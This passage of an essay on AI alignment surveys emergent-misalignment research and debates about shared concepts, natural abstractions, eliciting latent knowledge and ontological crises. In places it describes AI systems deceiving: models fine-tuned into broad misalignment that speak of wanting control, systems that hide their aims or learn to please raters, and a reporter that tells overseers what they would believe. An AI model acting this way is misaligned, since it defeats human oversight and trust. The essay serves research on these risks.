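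Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for the origin of similar features in four other models. They found recurring stories about villains and domination.

If a model is playing a villain, it has learned a human concept and is acting on it, which goes beyond what the caterer does. But the concept of a villain differs from the concept of harm. Real programmers who leave security holes are mostly careless, and few of them admire dictators. Leaving security holes and admiring dictators go together more in fiction than in life, so a link between them in the model is poor evidence that its boundary around harm matches the one people would draw on reflection.

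### Rival explanations

According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's earlier safety training. On this view, the model has lost some of what kept harmful answers in check, rather than turned towards evil. That may be part of the explanation, but Wang and colleagues found that a version of GPT-4o without such safety training also became broadly misaligned after being trained on bad advice. Before that, it gave harmful answers in only a few narrow areas.

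*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) poses a more serious challenge to the idea of a single concept. The researchers fine-tuned models on bad medical, financial and sports advice or on insecure code, then tested them on 822 ordinary requests. Before fine-tuning, they had compared the original model's activity on each request with its activity on the training examples. The less similar the two were, the less evil the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73.

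This figure probably overstates how predictable individual answers are, because it comes from averages over groups of up to 20 requests and from whichever layer of each model gave the best result. The advice datasets also lay closest to open-ended requests, which leave more room for a harmful answer, although this did not explain the result for insecure code. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) reached the compatible conclusion that the misalignment is broad but uneven, and that the original model's activity helps to predict where it will appear.

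The format of the training examples also mattered. When Li and colleagues rewrote the same bad advice as computer code, misalignment fell by an average of 52.5 per cent across the datasets they converted. A model with a single concept of bad advice should recognise it in either format.

They also compared the internal changes each dataset produced, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for changes in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. In one model, bad medical and bad financial advice produced similar changes (0.77), but bad medical advice and insecure code did not (−0.04). Removing the direction linked to insecure code from a model trained on bad medical advice made that model more misaligned. If both datasets had reversed a single variable for good and bad, removing that direction should have reduced the misalignment.

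Wang and colleagues had already seen signs of more than one variable. Models trained on insecure code more often spoke of wanting control, while those trained on bad advice more often gave harmful advice, and no single feature reproduced either pattern. The effect may also be less robust than first reported. In Nadaf's experiments, training on insecure code framed as educational led to misaligned answers at least as often as training on plain insecure code (4.5 to 8 per cent, compared with 1.8 to 5.2). *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found little evidence that the change has a stable internal sign, and suggests that some of the behaviour reflects surface properties of the training data.

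Together, these studies suggest that models contain several overlapping features linking different kinds of bad conduct. Bad advice on one subject affects advice on others too reliably for the subjects to be separate, but a single central variable would not easily explain the failed transfer between medical advice and code.

### Whether a model's concept of good is stable

Even if an AI had a single concept of good, it could match people's only in familiar cases. In *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, Kulveit discusses Claude Opus 3, an Anthropic model whose behaviour leads some people to think that training can find a general, perhaps natural, abstraction of good. He says he doesn't know whether they are right. He thinks the model may be genuinely good, but that its concept of good could agree with people's in very many respects and still differ from theirs under strong optimisation, as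 image classifiers' concept of an apple does.

His readers disagreed about where the human concept of "good" comes from. One argued that moral instincts evolved in intelligent primates that cooperate in large groups of mostly unrelated individuals. People in every culture would then share an idea of good that an intelligent species with the social life of ants might lack. Another asked whether language models, which have no such history, should be expected to have a different idea. These models learn from human writing, which could give them the same judgements as people in the cases people write about, but not the instincts that would extend those judgements to new cases. The first reader to comment guessed that different kinds of agent would not reliably reach the concept of "good", but said it might be natural for an agent trying to predict people.

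An experiment could test whether a model's concept is stable or holds only near its training data by searching for the point where its agreement with people starts to fall. Researchers would ask the model to judge cases of harm and consent that were less and less like its training data. They would also search for plans that the model rated increasingly highly, and have people discuss and then judge those plans. Running the same search against individual people's ratings would show how much disagreement to expect between two humans. If the model's concept is stable, it should match people's judgments about as well as another person would, however long the search continues. If the concept holds only near the training data, agreement should fall as the search goes on, and separately trained models should fail in different ways. The experiment would have to test both what the model says and what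 it chooses when it acts, since a model could pass one test and fail the other.

Training models on different text would help show whether agreement comes from the shared data. For example, researchers could train a model only on writing from before 1900, when many authors admired colonial conquest, and then fine-tune it on bad advice. If the model began to defend conquest more strongly, its concept of bad would extend beyond the opinions in its training text. If it instead rejected whatever those authors approved of, including conquest, it would have learned the moral opinions of the period.

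## What shared abstractions would do for alignment

People who want an AI to act as they intend have to convey a goal to it, find out what it is planning, or both. Each requires some match between their concepts and the AI's.

### What fails without a translation

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth worked through what would happen if nobody could translate human concepts faithfully into the ontology of a very capable AI. He concluded that almost every technical approach to alignment would fail:

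- value alignment: designers could not make human values the system's goal, because it would have no way to represent them;
- instruction following: the system could not reliably do what people mean, because their words would have no faithful counterpart inside it;
- keeping people alive: a system that wanted to preserve "humans" would preserve whatever fitted its own version of the concept, and could replace people with something cheaper to keep;
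- interpretability, the study of what happens inside networks: researchers would find only loose correlations with familiar concepts, which would break down in new situations;
- corrigibility, or willingness to accept correction: designers could not instil it unless the concept is natural enough to translate even into an alien ontology.

Wentworth describes that last exception as one of Yudkowsky's hopes, but Yudkowsky replied that corrigibility, like human values, is heavily mind-dependent. A corrigible system has to notice when its own actions would interfere with people's decision to correct it, so the concept is partly about the system itself.

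In Wentworth's story, a poor translation can work well at first and cause harm only later, once a powerful system has changed the world so much that it reaches cases where the translation fails. A system that could foresee this would have a reason to hide its aims until then.

Wentworth thinks it more realistic that a translation exists but is very long. That case is nearly as bad, because people would need very high precision to instil the translation in an AI. Suppose training sets each bit of a translation correctly 99 per cent of the time. A 10-bit translation would come out entirely right about 90 per cent of the time, but a 1,000-bit translation only about once in 23,000 attempts. Some wrong bits would do little harm, but a system that pursues its goal to extremes is likely to run into the errors that matter. Natural latents could help researchers identify concepts that are sure to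 have a translation, though the theorems don't guarantee a short one.

One participant in the discussion of Wentworth's post thought the system could do the translating itself, just as a five-year-old who doesn't know an adult's definition of "heavy" can still ask an adult for a heavy thing. Someone else answered that this works only while the adult means well, because an adult can understand the request without wanting to fulfill it. The first participant's point weakens the claim that people could never communicate with such a system, but people would still be relying on the system's goodwill, which they wanted the translation to secure.

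### Pointing at a concept the system already has

If the translation between human concepts and the system's is short, the system may already have the concept that its designers want it to act on. In *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth considered whether ordinary training might then produce an aligned AI, and put the chance at about 10 per cent.

A system can contain a concept without making it easy to point to. A simulation of every molecule in a forest contains everything there is to know about its trees, but nothing in it marks which molecules make up a tree. Anyone who wanted to give the simulation a goal about trees would have to supply that information. Many image networks make this much easier, because a single neuron, or a simple combination of a few, becomes active when a picture contains a tree.

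Wentworth thought it about 70 per cent likely that networks trained for prediction would end up with a similarly simple representation of human values. Human values could be natural in this sense even though evolution produced them as an untidy collection of useful habits. A tree is also an untidy product of evolution, and "tree" still summarises what matters at a distance. He expected people to have values in roughly the way that trees have branching patterns. He later said that the estimate was about the things people care about, and that he was less sure whether "human values" is itself a natural abstraction.

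The next step is to train the network on data about what people want. All such data are imperfect because they record what people said or how they rated something, not their values. Wentworth suggests they might still be good enough if the network already has a concept of human values, because using that concept would be an easy way to score well.

For example, suppose people rate medical advice and tend to favour confident answers. The network could learn to give advice that helps patients, or advice that raters like. If the two differ in one case in 100, there is a 60 per cent chance that 50 ratings will include no such case. With 500 ratings, the chance is below 1 per cent, and a network that models the raters will then score better. The data therefore have to be good enough to direct the network to human values but too poor for it to learn the raters' habits. Wentworth says there may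 be no data that meet both conditions.

He gave the second step a 10 to 20 per cent chance of working if the first did. Even this estimate may be too high, because a network trained on human writing will also have concepts for what various groups of people *say* about values. Ratings depend on what people say, so one of these concepts could easily fit the data better than the values themselves. Trial and error might not help either, because designers who keep systems that seem to behave well will also keep those that are only good at appearing to behave well.

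If alignment by default worked, the AI would be pursuing a basically correct model of human values, and Wentworth thinks people could use it to design its successors. A system that only tried to look helpful would instead design a successor better at looking helpful. But nobody would know for certain which kind of system they had.

### Retargeting the search

Wentworth's *Just Retarget the Search* proposal, in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), would leave less to luck. It assumes that the natural abstraction hypothesis holds and that a capable AI contains a general search process, which looks for ways to achieve whatever goal it receives. Researchers would then take three steps:

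1. Find the system's internal concept for the goal they want it to have.
2. Find the search process.
3. Edit the system so that the search pursues that concept.

This method would remove the risk that training produces a different goal from the one the designers chose, but they would still have to choose the right one. Wentworth guessed that a system would be more likely to have a convenient representation of "what the user intends" than of "human values", and that researchers might have to build the goal out of several of the system's concepts. He did not think the method was robust enough to try on a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

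Researchers may also find a concept that is too vague to use. *The pointer resolution problem* objects that a network's concepts for what people care about could be very fuzzy. A fuzzy concept of harm might be enough to predict a conversation but not to settle whether an unfamiliar technology is harmful.

### What is true and what people would conclude

In *[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions*, AI researcher Leo Gao explains why he is no longer optimistic that designers could simply point a system at the human values it had learned from text. A network's model of how people label trees also covers convincing fakes, such as a phone mast shaped like a pine. If researchers make that model the target of the system's search, the system can satisfy it by cutting down a tree and putting up a papier-mâché copy.

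People mean more by "tree" than whatever they would first judge to be one. They would defer to a biology textbook, and to better science after that, so one could define a real tree as whatever people would call a tree at the end of this process of correction. Gao points out that the process might never settle on an answer, or might settle on a wrong one. People's present judgement is also much more useful than the outcome of this process for predicting what they will do this afternoon.

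Asking for "what is actually a tree" in plain English doesn't solve the problem, because the system still has to interpret the word "actually". Gao's remaining optimism depends largely on shared abstractions. If the network's best model of the world has a variable for living trees, or variables that combine easily into one, training with good enough supervision might get the network to use them. But he expects a system's ontology to diverge further from people's as the system becomes more capable.

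A reader suggested that the human concept, errors included, might be good enough for an honest AI that helps build its successor. Gao agreed this was plausible, but his argument was about far more capable systems, which would search hard enough to exploit the errors.

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu studied the same gap in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center. They imagined an AI that operates a vault containing a diamond. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show. If a thief took the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens, the camera would show nothing wrong. The predictor may still contain the information that the diamond is gone, since it had to predict what the thief would do.

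To get at this information, engineers train another network, the reporter, to answer questions using the predictor's internal activity. They can train it only on cases where they know the answer. Two very different reporters would do equally well on those cases:

- a direct translator, which finds out from the predictor whether the diamond is there;
- a human simulator, which works out what a person watching the video would believe.

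They give different answers only when the video would fool a person, and the engineers can't label those cases correctly because it would fool them too.

Shared abstractions would make the direct translator easier to learn. If the predictor has a variable for the diamond's location, the translator only has to read it. If the predictor tracks individual atoms instead, the translator has to identify the diamond among them, and simulating the viewer may be simpler. But a predictor that often deals with people will probably already have a model of their judgements, which would make simulating the viewer easier too. Sharing the concept of a diamond therefore makes it more likely that training produces the direct translator, but doesn't guarantee it.

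Gao repeats an argument by the researcher Collin Burns that the direct translator may have a short description in principle. A list of correct answers to questions that no human can yet answer, such as whether the Riemann hypothesis (a conjecture about prime numbers) is true, could distinguish it from a reporter that only simulated human beliefs, which would get many of them wrong. If each answer ruled out half of the remaining candidates, 20 answers would reduce a million candidates to about one. But nobody has such a list, and a translator with a short description could still require an enormous amount of computation to run.

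### Whether anyone can aim the system

Even if all these concepts had short translations, Yudkowsky would still doubt whether machine learning can reliably point an AI in any direction its builders choose.

Wentworth replied that the two of them probably disagree little about this, since he doesn't expect training to aim a system reliably either. He named retargeting the search as one method he could place some hope in. He therefore sees shared concepts as necessary for alignment but not sufficient.

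Carlsmith is somewhat more optimistic about training. Natural selection could not have made early humans care about inclusive genetic fitness, because they had no such concept. Language models learn what "honesty" and "helpfulness" mean while learning to predict text, before the training that shapes their behaviour. He thinks this makes such concepts more likely to become part of their motives, though he accepts that a system can know a concept without being motivated by it.

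Much of the discussion of Wentworth's direct-editing proposal was about whether capable systems would contain a search that someone could redirect. One critic noted that a system able to perform 10¹⁵ operations cannot compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It must rely on shortcuts to suggest a few good ones, and those shortcuts may suit only its original goal. For example, a chess program's rules for judging who is winning would be of little use if its goal were changed to collecting as many pawns as possible.

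Wentworth answered that many shortcuts depend on the surroundings, not the goal. In a maze, the straight-line distance to the exit roughly indicates how far away it is, and the same calculation works for any other destination. He also pointed out that people can pursue goals they have never had before. One of his examples was a man whose job had required him to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice and ship books abroad in time for Christmas. This shows that a general search is possible, but human employees also bring habits and motives that their employers can't edit.

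Even if researchers found the concept of flourishing in a system, they would still need to know how the system used it. A participant in the discussion of Wentworth's 2024 post argued that MIRI's worry was mainly about this. A process that uses the concept might be planning to promote flourishing, predicting what a person will say about it, or doing something with no human counterpart.

### When most concepts match

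A few unshared concepts could prevent people from understanding a system. Suppose people recognise 95 per cent of a system's concepts, and each plan uses 20 of the system's concepts, chosen independently. People would then recognise every concept in only about 36 per cent of plans. An inspector could understand 19 of the concepts in a plan for a city's water supply and still be unable to tell whether the plan was safe, if the remaining concept described what the system would add to the water.

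Present methods leave a larger share unexplained. In the same discussion, a GPT-4 study's first author warned against reading too much into familiar-looking features. The study had used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's activity into 16 million features, which by one measure captured only about 10 per cent of what the model had gained from training. Familiar labels can also be wrong. A neuron in the older model GPT-2 seemed to respond to the word "stop", but it ignored most uses of the word and responded to phrases such as "don't stop" and "won't stop".

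The unrecognised share may include technical details that don't affect safety, but it may also include the concepts that matter most, as Yudkowsky's account of mind-dependent concepts would suggest. Another participant therefore argued that some overlap was very far from showing that the concepts needed to control an AI would match.

### Making diamonds and helping people flourish

We can see how much shared low-level abstractions can settle by comparing two systems, one whose goal is to make as much diamond as possible and another whose goal is to help people flourish.

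Diamond is carbon in which each atom bonds to four neighbours in a repeating pattern. If the system shares the concepts of carbon, bond and number, it will agree with people about almost every stone, and it will be able to distinguish diamond from cubic zirconia even when a jeweller can't. A few questions remain, such as how small a crystal can be and still count as diamond, but chemists could settle them in a paragraph.

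Agreement about the goal does not make the system safe. An adult's body contains roughly 13 kilograms of carbon, and the concept of a diamond does not exclude diamonds made from that carbon. The system's designers would have to add that people must come to no harm, and "harm" is not a low-level concept.

The diamond goal can also become undefined if the system replaces its model of physics. Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) describes how an agent's goal may refer to objects in its model of the world that don't appear in a better model it later adopts. Suppose the system's first model treats carbon atoms as basic objects and its goal counts them. If it then adopts a model made only of quantum fields, in which no variable is labelled "carbon", its goal is undefined until it decides what to count instead.

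De Blanc explored ways for an agent to carry a goal from its old model of the world to a new one when both models have a finite number of states. Roughly, the agent matches new states to old ones so that each action has effects as similar as possible in both models. The match can be probabilistic. If diamond was worth 1 and graphite 0, a new state that matches diamond with probability 0.9 and graphite with probability 0.1 is worth 0.9.

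The method should work well for diamonds, because any better theory of physics must still predict that they scratch glass and turn to graphite when strongly heated without air. Some patterns in the quantum fields will behave as carbon atoms did in the old theory. A former MIRI researcher recalled that Yudkowsky had been fairly optimistic about this problem because carbon atoms in a diamond are a stable concept.

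New physics can still reveal cases that the old goal doesn't cover. A crystal of anticarbon, the antimatter version of carbon, should have the same structure as diamond, but a system that had no concept of antimatter would have no rule about whether to count it as diamond. People might not care much, but a system trying to make as much diamond as possible would have a reason to prefer whichever interpretation was easiest to satisfy.

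Shared low-level abstractions settle much less when the goal is human flourishing. If the residents of a town took a drug that kept them contented and idle, the system and its makers could agree on every physical fact about them, including how many were alive, what they ate, how long they slept and which chemicals were in their blood, yet disagree about whether they were flourishing.

A better model of the world may make the disagreement worse. If the system learned to copy a person's brain into a computer, it would need to know whether the copy was a person and whether its happiness counted. One participant in the 2024 discussion thought such a copy could be human in the ways that matter, so they weren't sure that a future run by AIs with a strange concept of "human" would be worthless. Another thought that "diamond" has a clear natural abstraction but "human" does not, because people mean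 different things by the word and few know exactly what they mean. De Blanc's method can't resolve such cases by matching behaviour, because people would still disagree even if the copy behaved exactly like the original.

A concept can also rest on a mistake. A four-year-old may think that governments do bad things because they contain Evil people, and that the solution is to replace those people with Good ones. An adult can understand this plan completely and still see no sensible way to carry it out. One pessimist about natural abstractions expects a superintelligence to see many human goals this way. If so, it could understand the human concepts perfectly and still not know how to act on them.

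### How close the match has to be

Carlsmith accepts that AI systems may have alien motives but doubts that this alone makes them unsafe. He agrees that an AI's values may have to be exactly right if designers want to trust it to shape the whole future without correction. He would rather build systems that follow instructions and refuse to seize power, whose values might only need to be approximately right.

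He compares an AI that cares about honesty with one that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty in every training case but differs from it in some others. The second AI is dangerous only if it meets a case where the concepts differ and the difference leads to serious harm. Two honest people also disagree about some contrived examples, but one can usually trust both with money.

Carlsmith's argument depends partly on how a system uses a concept. A network can recognise a cat in an unfamiliar photograph even if the possible image it would score as most cat-like looks nothing like a cat to a person. He hopes that an AI would likewise use its concept of honesty to recognise and reject dishonest plans, rather than to search for the most honest plan imaginable.

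However, the system's other goals may lead it to plans that this filter wrongly passes. Suppose its concept matches the human verdict on 999 plans in 1,000. If it considers one ordinary plan, the risk of a wrong verdict is about one in 1,000. If it searches a million plans for the most profitable one that passes, it will misjudge about 1,000 of them, and the plan it chooses could easily be a dishonest one that passed by mistake. Carlsmith recognises this danger and notes that it applies to human-like concepts too. He therefore also wants to limit the harmful options available to an AI, and places most of his hope in systems of intermediate ability that could help with later safety research. He thinks relying on alien motives in a full superintelligence would be extremely dangerous.

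Matching human concepts exactly might still not be enough. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, imagines that ants have somehow managed to make humans serve them. The humans can understand anything an ant can, so the ants' concepts translate without difficulty. The trouble is that those concepts do not cover most of what humans could do. Conitzer tells the story in seven versions:

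| What the humans do | What happens |
|---|---|
| Carry out familiar tasks, such as building bridges and killing anteaters | A disease destroys colonies because nobody has studied disease |
| Seek the satisfaction of killing anteaters | They farm anteaters and release them beside colonies |
| Study the world, but help only in the old ways | They identify a deadly fungus and do nothing about it |
| Study the world and only give information | They can't explain infection to the ants |
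| Act on their knowledge, but only in ways that ants recognise | They lead infected ants away but may not develop a medicine |
| Do anything that leaves anthills and the ants' surroundings unchanged | They settle other planets to protect the ants, which can never leave Earth |
| Do what a council thinks the ants would want if they understood everything | They send some ants through space at close to the speed of light |

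The ants could have understood an order to kill anteaters, but they could not have foreseen anteater farms or recognised one afterwards. The council has the opposite problem, because an ant able to form an opinion about space travel would no longer be much like an ant. There may therefore be no fact about what the ants would want. Conitzer suggests that the difficulty would be smaller if there are moral facts that a superintelligence could discover for itself and would act on.

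Carlsmith's plan is closest to the versions in which the humans do only what the ants can recognise or instruct. Those versions are fairly safe, but they rule out much of the help a superintelligence could give. Conitzer accepts that such methods may suit systems whose decisions people could understand with enough effort.

The comparison with ants may exaggerate the gap, because people, unlike ants, can study. Chess grandmasters learned some of AlphaZero's ideas from a few examples, and a superintelligence could be a patient teacher. Conitzer doubts that teaching would always be enough, since people still struggle to grasp quantum physics intuitively a century after its discovery. But engineers use quantum physics to design lasers and computer chips, so people can make some good decisions with concepts they can't picture.
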